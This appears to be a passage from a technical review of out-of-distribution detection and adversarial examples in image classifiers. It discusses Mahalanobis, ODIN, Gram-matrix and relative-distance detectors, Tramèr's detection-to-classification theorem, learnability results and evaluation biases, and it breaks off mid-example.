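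The Mahalanobis detector takes the same step with its own score, x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇M(x)). Lee and colleagues report that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, the step raised the share of OOD images caught at the usual threshold from 54.5% to 92.3%.

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) perturbs the input to lower its score, as an attacker would. Its detector uses the lowest score it finds within a distance ε of the input, because OOD scores tend to fall further than in-distribution ones. This seems to conflict with ODIN, which relies on in-distribution images having larger gradients. To first order, a step down lowers a score by as much as a step up raises it, so in-distribution scores should also fall further. The two observations are compatible only if they concern different scores, or steps too large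 for the first-order approximation to hold.

### Content, distance and intent

Rejecting an OOD input is usually the best a classifier can do, since none of its labels fits. An adversarial example does have a correct label, which a better classifier would assign instead of rejecting the input.

An adversarial image is also usually closer to its original in pixel values than an unrelated image is. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the Euclidean distance from the original is 1.7. Two unrelated images whose values each differ by a quarter of the brightness range are 13.9 apart. Inside the network, the adversarial image can be the farther of the two, because the attacker chooses small pixel changes that have a large effect on the output.

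The third difference is that an attacker can adapt to the detector, whereas natural inputs do not. For example, an attacker who learns that the detector uses a nearest-neighbour score can look for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector.

For this reason the two problems need different measures of success. AUROC is an average over pairs of inputs. If the OOD test set resembles what the system will meet, this average predicts how the detector will perform, and a rare kind of failure lowers it only slightly. For adversarial examples, the usual measure has a maximum inside the average:

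robust error = average over (x, y) of the maximum over x̂ within ε of x of [1 if the system fails on x̂, 0 otherwise]

The image x and its true label y still come from the data distribution, but an attacker chooses the altered version x̂. Suppose each image has 1,000 altered versions that fool the classifier, and a detector catches 999 of them, for an average detection rate of 99.9%. An attacker who can find the remaining version succeeds on every image, so the robust error is 100%. A test on a fixed set of FGSM or PGD images measures average performance on those attacks' output, which can be far from the worst case.

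### Are adversarial examples out-of-distribution?

As a group, adversarial examples clearly follow a different distribution from ordinary test images, since classifiers get far more of them wrong. But *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out that "out-of-distribution" describes a single image poorly, and instead examines whether the image lies on the data manifold, the thin surface that natural images are thought to occupy in the space of all possible pixel values. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values look like noise, and only a few directions of change lead from one plausible photograph to another.

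*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) builds a detector on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) tested this idea by finding the nearest point on the manifold to each altered image. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had moved the image off the manifold nearly at right angles. In the EMNIST set of handwritten characters, for example, some background pixels are always the same, so an image that changes them has zero probability under the data distribution. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several other papers that reach similar conclusions, but notes that their experiments used synthetic data and small datasets.

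Lee and colleagues found that the distance score they use to detect OOD images also flags images from several attacks, so those attacks leave unusual traces in the network's internal features. But the traces may be by-products of particular attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties researchers had believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

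Attacks can also stay on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses an artificial dataset whose points lie on spheres, so the manifold is known exactly. Its attack keeps each point at the same distance from the centre, so the adversarial examples belong to the data distribution. The manifold of real images has to be approximated, and *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that, with such approximations, on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones.

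### Fragile but real patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a different explanation. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.8 for ear shape, and an attacker can reduce this to 0.6. For a faint texture it averages 0.5, and an attacker can push it to −0.7. Standard training uses both features because both help with ordinary images, but the texture is non-robust, so an attacker can change it to make the classifier err.

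Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Take each CIFAR-10 training image and choose a different class as its target.
2. Alter the image slightly, so that a standard classifier assigns it to the target class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the label looks wrong.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

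When the targets were random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. A little of this could come from robust features that the perturbation strengthens. A second version of the experiment ruled that out by fixing the target for each class, so that every aeroplane was labelled "car", for instance. A network that learned from the visible content would label real aeroplanes as cars and do worse than guessing, but the classifier trained this way got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

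This also explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and the original attack most often fooled those that learned most from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the name "features", arguing that patterns as useful as natural ones should also let a network learn good general representations.

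The experiment doesn't entirely refute the OOD view. In a normal photograph of a cat, the shape and the faint textures both indicate a cat. An altered photograph can have the shape of a cat and the textures of a dog. Each pattern is familiar, but the combination may be very rare in the training data.

Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use an ensemble to separate the two kinds. They attack one network and show the original and altered images to four others, trained identically from different random starts. If the average prediction of those four changes about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, the attack has used patterns that all the networks learned. If it hardly changes, the attack has exploited a "bug", a flaw specific to the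 attacked network.

Some successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network moved the other networks' prediction by less than a tenth of the normal difference between classes. These made up 64% of successful attacks with changes of up to 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations thus often exploit bugs, while the largest nearly always use shared patterns.

Crawford and colleagues also created attacks designed to leave the other networks' prediction unchanged. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, 86% of the resulting images went back to their original label, while 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label. A classifier trained on images from these attacks, with fixed targets, got 7.8% of ordinary images right, which is no better than guessing. In their repetition of the original experiment, the figure was 33.4%.

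These explanations lead to different expectations about detectors:

| If the altered image … | A detector should catch it by … | It should escape … |
|---|---|---|
| lies off the data manifold | measuring how unfamiliar it is, as for OOD inputs | rarely, unless the attack stays on the manifold |
| contains real patterns of the wrong class | finding patterns that contradict each other | scores that only check for a normal member of the predicted class, and ensembles that learned the same patterns |
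| exploits a bug in one network | comparing several networks, or applying small random changes | scores that accept a confident prediction from that network |

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) states the first expectation, that a model that is highly uncertain about every out-of-domain input could also detect adversarial attacks. The second row is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to reuse an OOD detector. At 8/255, a common limit in experiments, measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest that this row applies to most attacks on a standard network, and that identically trained networks will often make the same mistake. Such images may still have abnormal features in some layers, so the first two rows can both hold for the same image.

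### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computation, a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations half that size.

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version of x within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. A system that rejects everything is not robust, because it fails to label x.

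A classifier that never rejects can be built from this system. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2, it works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose the system is robust on x at a distance of 8, and an attacker moves x by 4 to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct because x̂ is within 8 of x. If it rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all inputs within 4 of x̂. The search will find an accepted input, since x is in that range and the system accepts it. Any accepted input it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from x, so its label is also correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at half the distance on every image where the original system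 was robust.

The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search takes the most computation. If each of 3,072 pixel values can move by up to four brightness levels either way, there are 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search is much faster, but it can miss the accepted inputs, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

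A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. It also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on ordinary images can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Neither construction needs more training data, and this makes the theorem a useful check on published results. The robustness of classifiers seems to be limited by data more than by computation, so a detector that implies a far more robust classifier deserves suspicion, even if nobody could afford to run that classifier. Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy implied by a detector's results as at least

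1 − (share of good inputs rejected + share of attacks missed + ordinary classification error)

One CIFAR-10 detector had values of 20%, 19% and 5% for perturbations of Euclidean size 4. Subtracting these from 100% leaves 56%, so the theorem implies a classifier with 56% accuracy under attacks of size 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The results of Lee and colleagues imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy when each pixel changes by at most 10/255, compared with 59% for the best classifier. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best at the time. Most of those papers had tested only fixed attacks, and average performance on fixed attacks is weak evidence about the worst case, which the theorem requires.

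Methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. A certified detector kept 37% accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier kept 39% at 4/255.

The theorem shows that a breakthrough in robust detection would also be a breakthrough in classification, but it doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. It also doesn't cover OOD inputs, because its construction recovers the correct label of a nearby image, and an input from an unknown class has no correct label to recover.

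### When OOD detection can be learned at all

OOD detection has a different theoretical obstacle, which remains even with unlimited computation. Fang, Li and colleagues study when an algorithm that sees only in-distribution data can learn to detect OOD inputs (*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2024, which extends a 2022 conference paper). They call the task learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every pair of in-distribution and OOD sources in a given family. This definition combines the two kinds of measure, since the error is an average over inputs but the guarantee has to hold for the worst pair of sources.

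If the family contains all possible pairs, the task is not learnable. One reason is that the two sources can overlap. Suppose half of the in-distribution inputs and half of the OOD inputs are of the same kind, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If 1% of incoming inputs are OOD, accepting the shared kind gives an error of 0.5% and rejecting it gives 49.5%. If 99% are OOD, the figures are reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can tell from them which rule is better. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, so the unknown proportion is not the only difficulty.

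The problem remains even without overlap, because any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and the data can't show whether a gap contains more in-distribution images or something else. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that the task is learnable without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but in the one-class case the set of available rules must then include almost every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, and there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10 size.

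The positive results need stronger assumptions. If the number of possible in-distribution sources is finite, the task is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. The condition requires that, for each in-distribution source, a single rule can come as close as desired to the lowest error on that source and on every OOD source that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues consider this condition realistic for far OOD images, which differ clearly in content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

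Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the amount of training data needed depend on the source, rather than requiring one amount that is enough for every source. A lack of overlap between in-distribution and OOD inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable, but a gap of more than some fixed distance τ is. Their general procedure accepts only inputs that cannot be OOD under the assumptions. With a gap of τ, this means accepting an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejecting all others. The rule never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the in-distribution region. It is essentially the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

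That rule also shows why a solution to the OOD problem may not help against attacks. Suppose τ is 5 and a test image lies 1 away from its nearest training image. An attacker who moves it by 1.7, the distance calculated above for a change of 8/255, leaves it at most 2.7 away, and the detector accepts it. Adversarial examples are built to stay close to the original image, so they lack the gap that makes far OOD inputs detectable, at least in pixel space. A detector that measures distance between internal features may find a gap there, but neither theory guarantees one, and an attacker who knows the detector can try to close it.

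## A layer-by-layer detector tried on both problems

Lee and colleagues (2018) computed the Mahalanobis score at several layers of a network instead of only the last, and used it to detect both OOD inputs and adversarial examples. They knew of no earlier detector that worked well on both.

### How the detector works

Image networks such as ResNet and DenseNet consist of a few large blocks of layers. The detector reads the output of each block and averages every channel's feature map into one number, so a block with 64 channels gives 64 features. It then works as follows:

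1. For each monitored layer ℓ, compute the average features of every class over the training images, and one covariance matrix shared by all classes.
2. For a new input x, find the class whose average is nearest at that layer, using the Mahalanobis distance.
3. Nudge the input by changing every pixel by ε in the direction that shortens this distance.
4. Run the nudged input through the network and compute the layer's Mahalanobis score Mℓ.
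5. Combine the layers into one score, S(x) = Σ αℓ Mℓ(x), where αℓ is the weight of layer ℓ.

Suppose a layer has two independent features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that is 2 away from the class average on the first feature gets a distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it is 2 away on the second feature instead, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

Lee and colleagues justify this distance by linking it to the softmax function. If the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities in exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier's features need not be normally distributed. As a check, they classified images by the nearest class average alone. With a ResNet, this got 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 93.6% for the softmax output. The class averages describe the features well enough for classification, though this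 is only indirect evidence about how the features are distributed. Haroush and colleagues found that giving each class its own covariance matrix, instead of a shared one, made detection much worse on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class.

The class averages and covariances need only training data, but the weights αℓ and the nudge size ε need examples of unwanted inputs. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression, which models the probability that an input is in-distribution as

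1 / (1 + exp(−(b + S(x))))

and chooses b and the weights so that the correct labels of the examples become as probable as possible. A layer that doesn't help to separate the examples gets a weight near zero. For each pair of in-distribution and OOD datasets, they used 1,000 validation images to fit the weights and to choose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

They measured how much each part contributes, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers. The table gives the percentage of house-number images the detector flags when it accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

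| Detector | House numbers caught |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5 |
| ODIN | 86.6 |
| Mahalanobis score, last layer | 54.5 |
| … with the nudge | 92.3 |
| … with all layers | 91.5 |
| … with both | 96.4 |

Either the nudge or the additional layers alone brings most of the improvement, and using both adds only four or five points. The plain score, which needs no example anomalies, does much worse than ODIN. The whole rise from 54.5% to 96.4% comes from the two parts that Lee and colleagues tuned on house numbers.

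The nudge also slows the detector, which has to compute a separate one for each layer. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, timed the detector on batches of 128 images with a DenseNet. The detector took 0.67 seconds per batch, compared with 0.19 for ODIN and 0.08 for a method that needs only one forward pass.

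### Tuning on one anomaly and testing on another

Because OOD examples are often unavailable, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with settings tuned on FGSM images instead. The table gives the percentage of OOD images caught, first after tuning on the OOD dataset itself and then after tuning on FGSM images.

| Network and training data | SVHN | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4 → 75.8 | 97.1 → 95.5 | 98.9 → 98.1 |
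| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9 → 41.9 | 90.9 → 70.3 | 90.9 → 56.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 → 89.6 | 95.0 → 94.9 | 97.2 → 97.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5 → 62.2 | 86.6 → 87.2 | 91.4 → 91.4 |

With networks trained on house numbers, no result changed by more than 4.3 points. Across all 18 combinations, the average detection rate fell from 94.7% to 86.2%, and five combinations account for nearly all of the loss. Lee and colleagues conclude that the detector keeps its performance without OOD examples. That is true of most combinations, but not of the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the detector missed more than half of the house numbers.

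They also state that their detector, tuned on FGSM images, outperforms ODIN tuned on OOD images. Their results support this in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all involve images of house numbers. For example, with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN caught 62.7% of these images.

A second experiment tested whether detectors tuned on one attack could catch another. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step several times, much as PGD does. Detectors tuned on FGSM images caught BIM images almost as well as detectors tuned on BIM, losing less than two points of AUROC in every case. The next table shows AUROC for the two attacks that search for the smallest change, first with settings tuned on the attack itself and then with settings tuned on FGSM.

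| Network and training data | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.6 → 78.1 | 95.8 → 93.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 85.3 → 82.0 | 91.8 → 91.0 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 95.7 → 72.2 | 92.2 → 86.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.4 → 83.4 | 87.3 → 88.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.6 → 75.6 | 87.1 → 86.2 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 95.1 → 93.5 | 97.0 → 97.0 |

The size of the pixel changes doesn't explain which attacks transfer. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.25 with FGSM, 0.36 with DeepFool and 0.08 with Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool is closer to FGSM by this measure, yet the detector tuned on FGSM detected Carlini-Wagner examples far better than DeepFool ones.

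DenseNets held up better than ResNets in both experiments. One possible reason is that a DenseNet's later layers also receive the earlier layers' features, so it matters less which layer gets the most weight.

### Why the fitted weights do not transfer

Lee and colleagues also tested each block of a DenseNet separately and found that the most useful block depended on the type of anomaly. For LSUN, TinyImageNet and DeepFool images, earlier blocks often did better than the last. Logistic regression gives the most weight to the layers that best separate its training examples, so the weights may work poorly on other anomalies.

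Suppose a detector uses scores from an early and a late layer, which are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on good inputs. FGSM images lower the early score by 4 on average and the late score by 0.5. House numbers lower the early score by 0.5 on average and the late score by 4. If the spread stays the same, logistic regression trained on FGSM images gives the early layer eight times the weight of the late one.

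With weights of 8 and 1, the combined score of good inputs has a standard deviation of √(8² + 1²) = 8.06, and 95% of good inputs score above −13.3. A typical FGSM image scores 8 × (−4) + (−0.5) = −32.5, so the detector rejects it. A typical house number scores 8 × (−0.5) + (−4) = −8, so the detector accepts it, even though its late score is four standard deviations below the average for good inputs.

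| Examples used for fitting | Weights (early, late) | FGSM images caught | House numbers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM images | 8, 1 | 99% | 26% |
| House numbers | 1, 8 | 26% | 99% |
| Equal numbers of both | 1, 1 | 94% | 94% |

Fitting the weights on both kinds of anomaly lowers detection of each by about five points and avoids the collapse, but it only helps with anomalies that resemble one of the two. If an anomaly lowers the scores of the same layers as FGSM images do, fitting the weights on FGSM images doesn't make it harder to detect. This would explain why the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 still caught 91.4% of LSUN scenes.

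The weights may not be the only cause of the losses. Tuning on FGSM images also resets ε, the size of the input perturbation, and the ablation shows that this perturbation can matter as much as the additional layers. Lee and colleagues changed the weights and ε together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

### One method, many fitted detectors

The same procedure applies to both problems, as the phrase "unified framework" in the paper's title suggests, but the best results come from a separate detector for every network, training set and anomaly. The detector that caught 96.4% of house numbers had weights fitted to house numbers, and the one with an AUROC of 95.8% on Carlini-Wagner images had weights fitted to that attack. A deployed system couldn't switch between these detectors because it doesn't know which kind of anomaly will arrive next.

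The versions tuned on FGSM come closest to a single detector for both problems. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they caught 75.8% of house numbers and 98.1% of LSUN scenes, and had an AUROC of 78.1% on DeepFool images. But these results came from two separate fits. For the attack experiments, Lee and colleagues added images with random noise to the fitting data. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) counts such images as in-distribution in a similar experiment, so a detector can't succeed by simply flagging noise. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether weights fitted on OOD images also detect attacks.

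### The criticism of tuning on test anomalies

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, objected to the usual practice of tuning a detector on the same OOD dataset used to test it. In their three-dataset alternative, the detector learns to separate in-distribution images from one OOD dataset, and the test uses a second, unseen OOD dataset.

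Shafaei and colleagues trained an ordinary binary classifier to tell in-distribution images from OOD ones. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but when they replaced the OOD dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. In general, the usual test, which uses the same OOD dataset for training and testing, overestimated performance most for methods with more freedom to adapt to the OOD examples. They didn't test the Mahalanobis detector, but it has more freedom than a score with a single threshold because it has a weight for each layer and a nudge size.

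Techapanurak and colleagues tuned the detector on each of about a dozen OOD datasets in turn and tested it on the others. The table gives AUROC for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Test dataset | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis, tuned on the test dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 77.4 | 96.5 | 68.9 (29.7) |
| TinyImageNet | 77.1 | 96.8 | 75.3 (26.0) |
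| LSUN | 78.4 | 97.0 | 76.6 (25.1) |

The rows of the original table must be the test datasets, because the figures for softmax confidence, which needs no tuning, match those from the separate test on each dataset. The caption wrongly describes the rows as the tuning datasets.

With the wrong examples, the detector did worse on average than softmax confidence. The standard deviation of its AUROC on house numbers was 29.7 points. It could hardly exceed 25 if every AUROC were between 50% and 100%, so in some runs the detector must have ranked house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-100 images. The problem was much smaller with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC on house numbers fell only from 99.3% to 98.6%.

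The best examples to tune on also depended on the test dataset. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on iSUN, LSUN or random noise worked best for detecting TinyImageNet photographs, while tuning on digits or letters worked best for detecting pictures of clothing.

Techapanurak and colleagues propose replacing the classifier's last layer with one that compares the direction of the feature vector to a direction for each class. The highest cosine similarity is the detection score, and the method has no settings to tune on OOD data. On house numbers it reached 96.9% in the setting of the table. However, the network has to be trained with the new layer, so the method isn't post-hoc, and the change lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.7%.

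*OpenOOD v1.5*, a later benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), names the work of Lee and colleagues among the studies that chose settings on test samples. To avoid "overoptimistic results", it provides separate validation images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test data. But for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the validation images come from 20 classes of TinyImageNet and the test data include images from its other classes, so a detector can still benefit from tuning on similar images.

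The choice of validation data still affects published comparisons. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned recent detectors on different datasets from the same benchmark and found that even the detectors' ranking could change. They also tested two substitutes for OOD data, random noise and FGSM images, and neither was consistently the best.

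Their own solution takes its example anomalies from the training set. They train several copies of the network, each without some of the classes, and choose the detector settings that best separate the left-out classes from the rest, on average across the copies. The original network then uses these settings. This worked better than the two substitutes when the detector had many settings, and about equally well when it had few. The method requires training extra networks, and left-out classes are still only one kind of anomaly. The ensemble of Vyas and colleagues, which also learned from left-out classes, did well on photographs and badly on random noise.

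### Detectors that need no example anomalies

The simplest remedy is to leave out the parts that need tuning. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) sets ε, the size of the nudge, to zero when no OOD samples are available, and *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) drops the fitted combination of layers. In the ablation on house numbers, leaving out both the nudge and the fitted combination lowered the detection rate from 96.4% to 54.5%. However, when *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tuned ε on three medical benchmarks and ImageNet, the best value was zero on three of the four.

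Haroush and colleagues combine the layers without fitted weights. They convert the Mahalanobis distance at each layer to a p-value and combine the p-values with Fisher's method. This improved on the original detector's results by 2.8% without perturbing the input or using OOD samples.

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, replace the distance as well. They found that detectors fitted on OOD examples transfer neither to other OOD datasets nor to other networks. Their own detector, GRAM, looks at which channels are active together. It writes a layer's activations as a matrix F, with a row for each channel and a column for each image position, and computes the Gram matrix

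G = F Fᵀ

To compute each entry, the detector multiplies two channels' activations at each position and adds up the products. If one channel has activations of 1 and 2 at two positions and another has 3 and 0, their entry is 1×3 + 2×0 = 3. Other versions of the matrix raise the activations to powers of up to 10 first and then take the corresponding root of each sum, which gives strong activations more influence.

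For every class, the method records the lowest and highest value of each entry over the training images. A new image is suspicious if its entries fall outside the range for its predicted class. If an entry's range for dogs is 4 to 10, a value of 3 adds (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25 to the image's deviation. The method divides each layer's total deviation by the average for held-out in-distribution images, which replaces the fitted weights, and then adds the results across layers.

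Sastry and Oore used the same trained networks as Lee and colleagues, so the results are comparable. These are the percentages of OOD images caught with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on the test dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM | Gram matrices, no anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 | 80.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 | 94.8 |
| LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 | 96.6 |

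Across 24 combinations of network and datasets, the Gram detector beat the other methods compared in 15 and roughly matched the best in 6. It was weaker with networks trained on house numbers. With the ResNet, it caught 85.8% of CIFAR-10 images, while the tuned Mahalanobis detector caught 98.4%. Sastry and Oore also report that it does poorly on near-OOD inputs, such as CIFAR-100 images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

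### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The plain Mahalanobis score is also weak on near-OOD data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to features that carry little information about the class. The paper split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The 120 directions with the most variation separated the two datasets. The remaining directions didn't, but together they added so much to the distance that they obscured the difference.

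Their remedy subtracts a background distance:

RMDₖ(x) = MDₖ(x) − MD₀(x)

MDₖ is the distance to class k, and MD₀ is the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training data without class labels. The detection score, −minₖ RMDₖ(x), in effect compares how likely the features are under the best-fitting class with how likely they are under the training data as a whole.

Suppose the useful directions contribute 20 to an in-distribution image's distance and the uninformative ones contribute 500, while for an OOD image they contribute 35 and 480. The totals are 520 and 515, so the OOD image looks slightly more normal. In the uninformative directions, the background distribution has almost the same shape as the classes, so it also gives 500 and 480. In the useful directions it is wider, because it covers all the classes, and might give 12 and 14. Subtracting the background totals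 of 512 and 494 leaves 8 for the in-distribution image and 21 for the OOD image, so the OOD image now ranks as more unusual.

The method has no settings to tune and needs only the last layer's features. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, just above softmax confidence at 80.1%. The gain was larger for text. With features from the language model BERT, AUROC for detecting user requests outside the known categories rose from 75.5% to 92.0%.

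The relative distance mostly lost its advantage when Ren and colleagues trained the pretrained networks further on the in-distribution data. On the same text task, the plain distance reached 97.9% and the relative one 97.6%. They suggest that this training removes many of the uninformative features that the subtraction would otherwise cancel. Genomic sequences were an exception, with 55.9% for the plain distance and 72.0% for the relative one.

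*Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every feature vector to length one before estimating the class averages and covariance, because the vectors' lengths vary widely within and between classes and affect the Mahalanobis distance.

Using only the last layer avoids fitting weights but can discard useful information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that intermediate layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet improve the nearest-neighbour score but not the relative Mahalanobis score. The best layer depended on the OOD data. One detector separated Textures better in earlier layers but separated NINCO, a set of near-OOD photographs, best in the last layer.

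In tests on several ImageNet networks, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found the last layer the most reliable, and switching to any single intermediate layer brought little or no improvement. On microscope images of tissue, however, *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) got its strongest results from early layers, where fine texture matters most. Its method uses the distribution of layers' scores on in-distribution images to choose which layers to combine, so it needs no example anomalies.

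## Why detectors for natural OOD inputs misjudge adversarial examples, and the reverse

Fitted weights are one reason a detector can catch one kind of unwanted input and miss another. Scores without fitted weights can also fail, because an attack may raise a score that an unfamiliar photograph would lower, or the reverse.

### Sixteen detectors under four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and measured how well 16 post-hoc detectors separated the attacked images from ordinary ones. They used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and masked PGD. Masked PGD changes only a small square of the image, but it can change those pixels by any amount, so the patch is visible. On ImageNet the square was 60 by 60 pixels, and FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 4/255. With a ResNet-50, DeepFool succeeded on every image, PGD and masked PGD on more than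 98%, and FGSM on 93%.

All four attacks targeted only the classifier. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) cites the study as evidence that an attacker can get OOD inputs past a detector, but none of the study's experiments tested this.

The table gives AUROC in percent for nine of the 16 scores, using the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

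| Score | FGSM | PGD | Masked PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.5 | 4.1 | 22.2 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 74.4 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 63.8 |
| ODIN | 72.6 | 0.9 | 15.9 | 65.5 |
| SCALE | 66.3 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 57.8 |
| GRAM | 59.7 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 55.0 |
| ViM | 71.3 | 5.2 | 24.5 | 59.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 68.4 | 55.7 | 48.4 | 58.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.3 | 95.2 | 51.0 | 65.1 |
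| Mahalanobis | 52.9 | 99.95 | 90.0 | 49.2 |

An AUROC of 0.1% means the attacked image looked more in-distribution than the ordinary one in 99.9% of pairs. Under PGD, 12 of the 16 scores had an AUROC below 6%. GRAM had the lowest of all even though it relies on internal features, so using them doesn't prevent this failure. The Mahalanobis score was almost perfect under PGD but no better than guessing under DeepFool.

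Lorenz and colleagues conclude that only the two Mahalanobis scores partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on this network. Their results support this for PGD, but the energy score detected FGSM better than either Mahalanobis score, and the relative Mahalanobis score performed at chance on masked PGD.

The paper's results table also appears to contain a copying error. The columns for ImageNet-200 and for a Swin-T network trained on the full ImageNet are identical, and within them FGSM and DeepFool have the same AUROC figures. The results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ResNet-50 don't have this problem.

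### How a strong attack makes an image look familiar

Suppose a classifier has three classes and the first is correct. The table shows an original image and two attacked versions. PGD tries to raise the loss, which is −log of the probability of the correct class.

| Image | Logits | Highest probability | Energy score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
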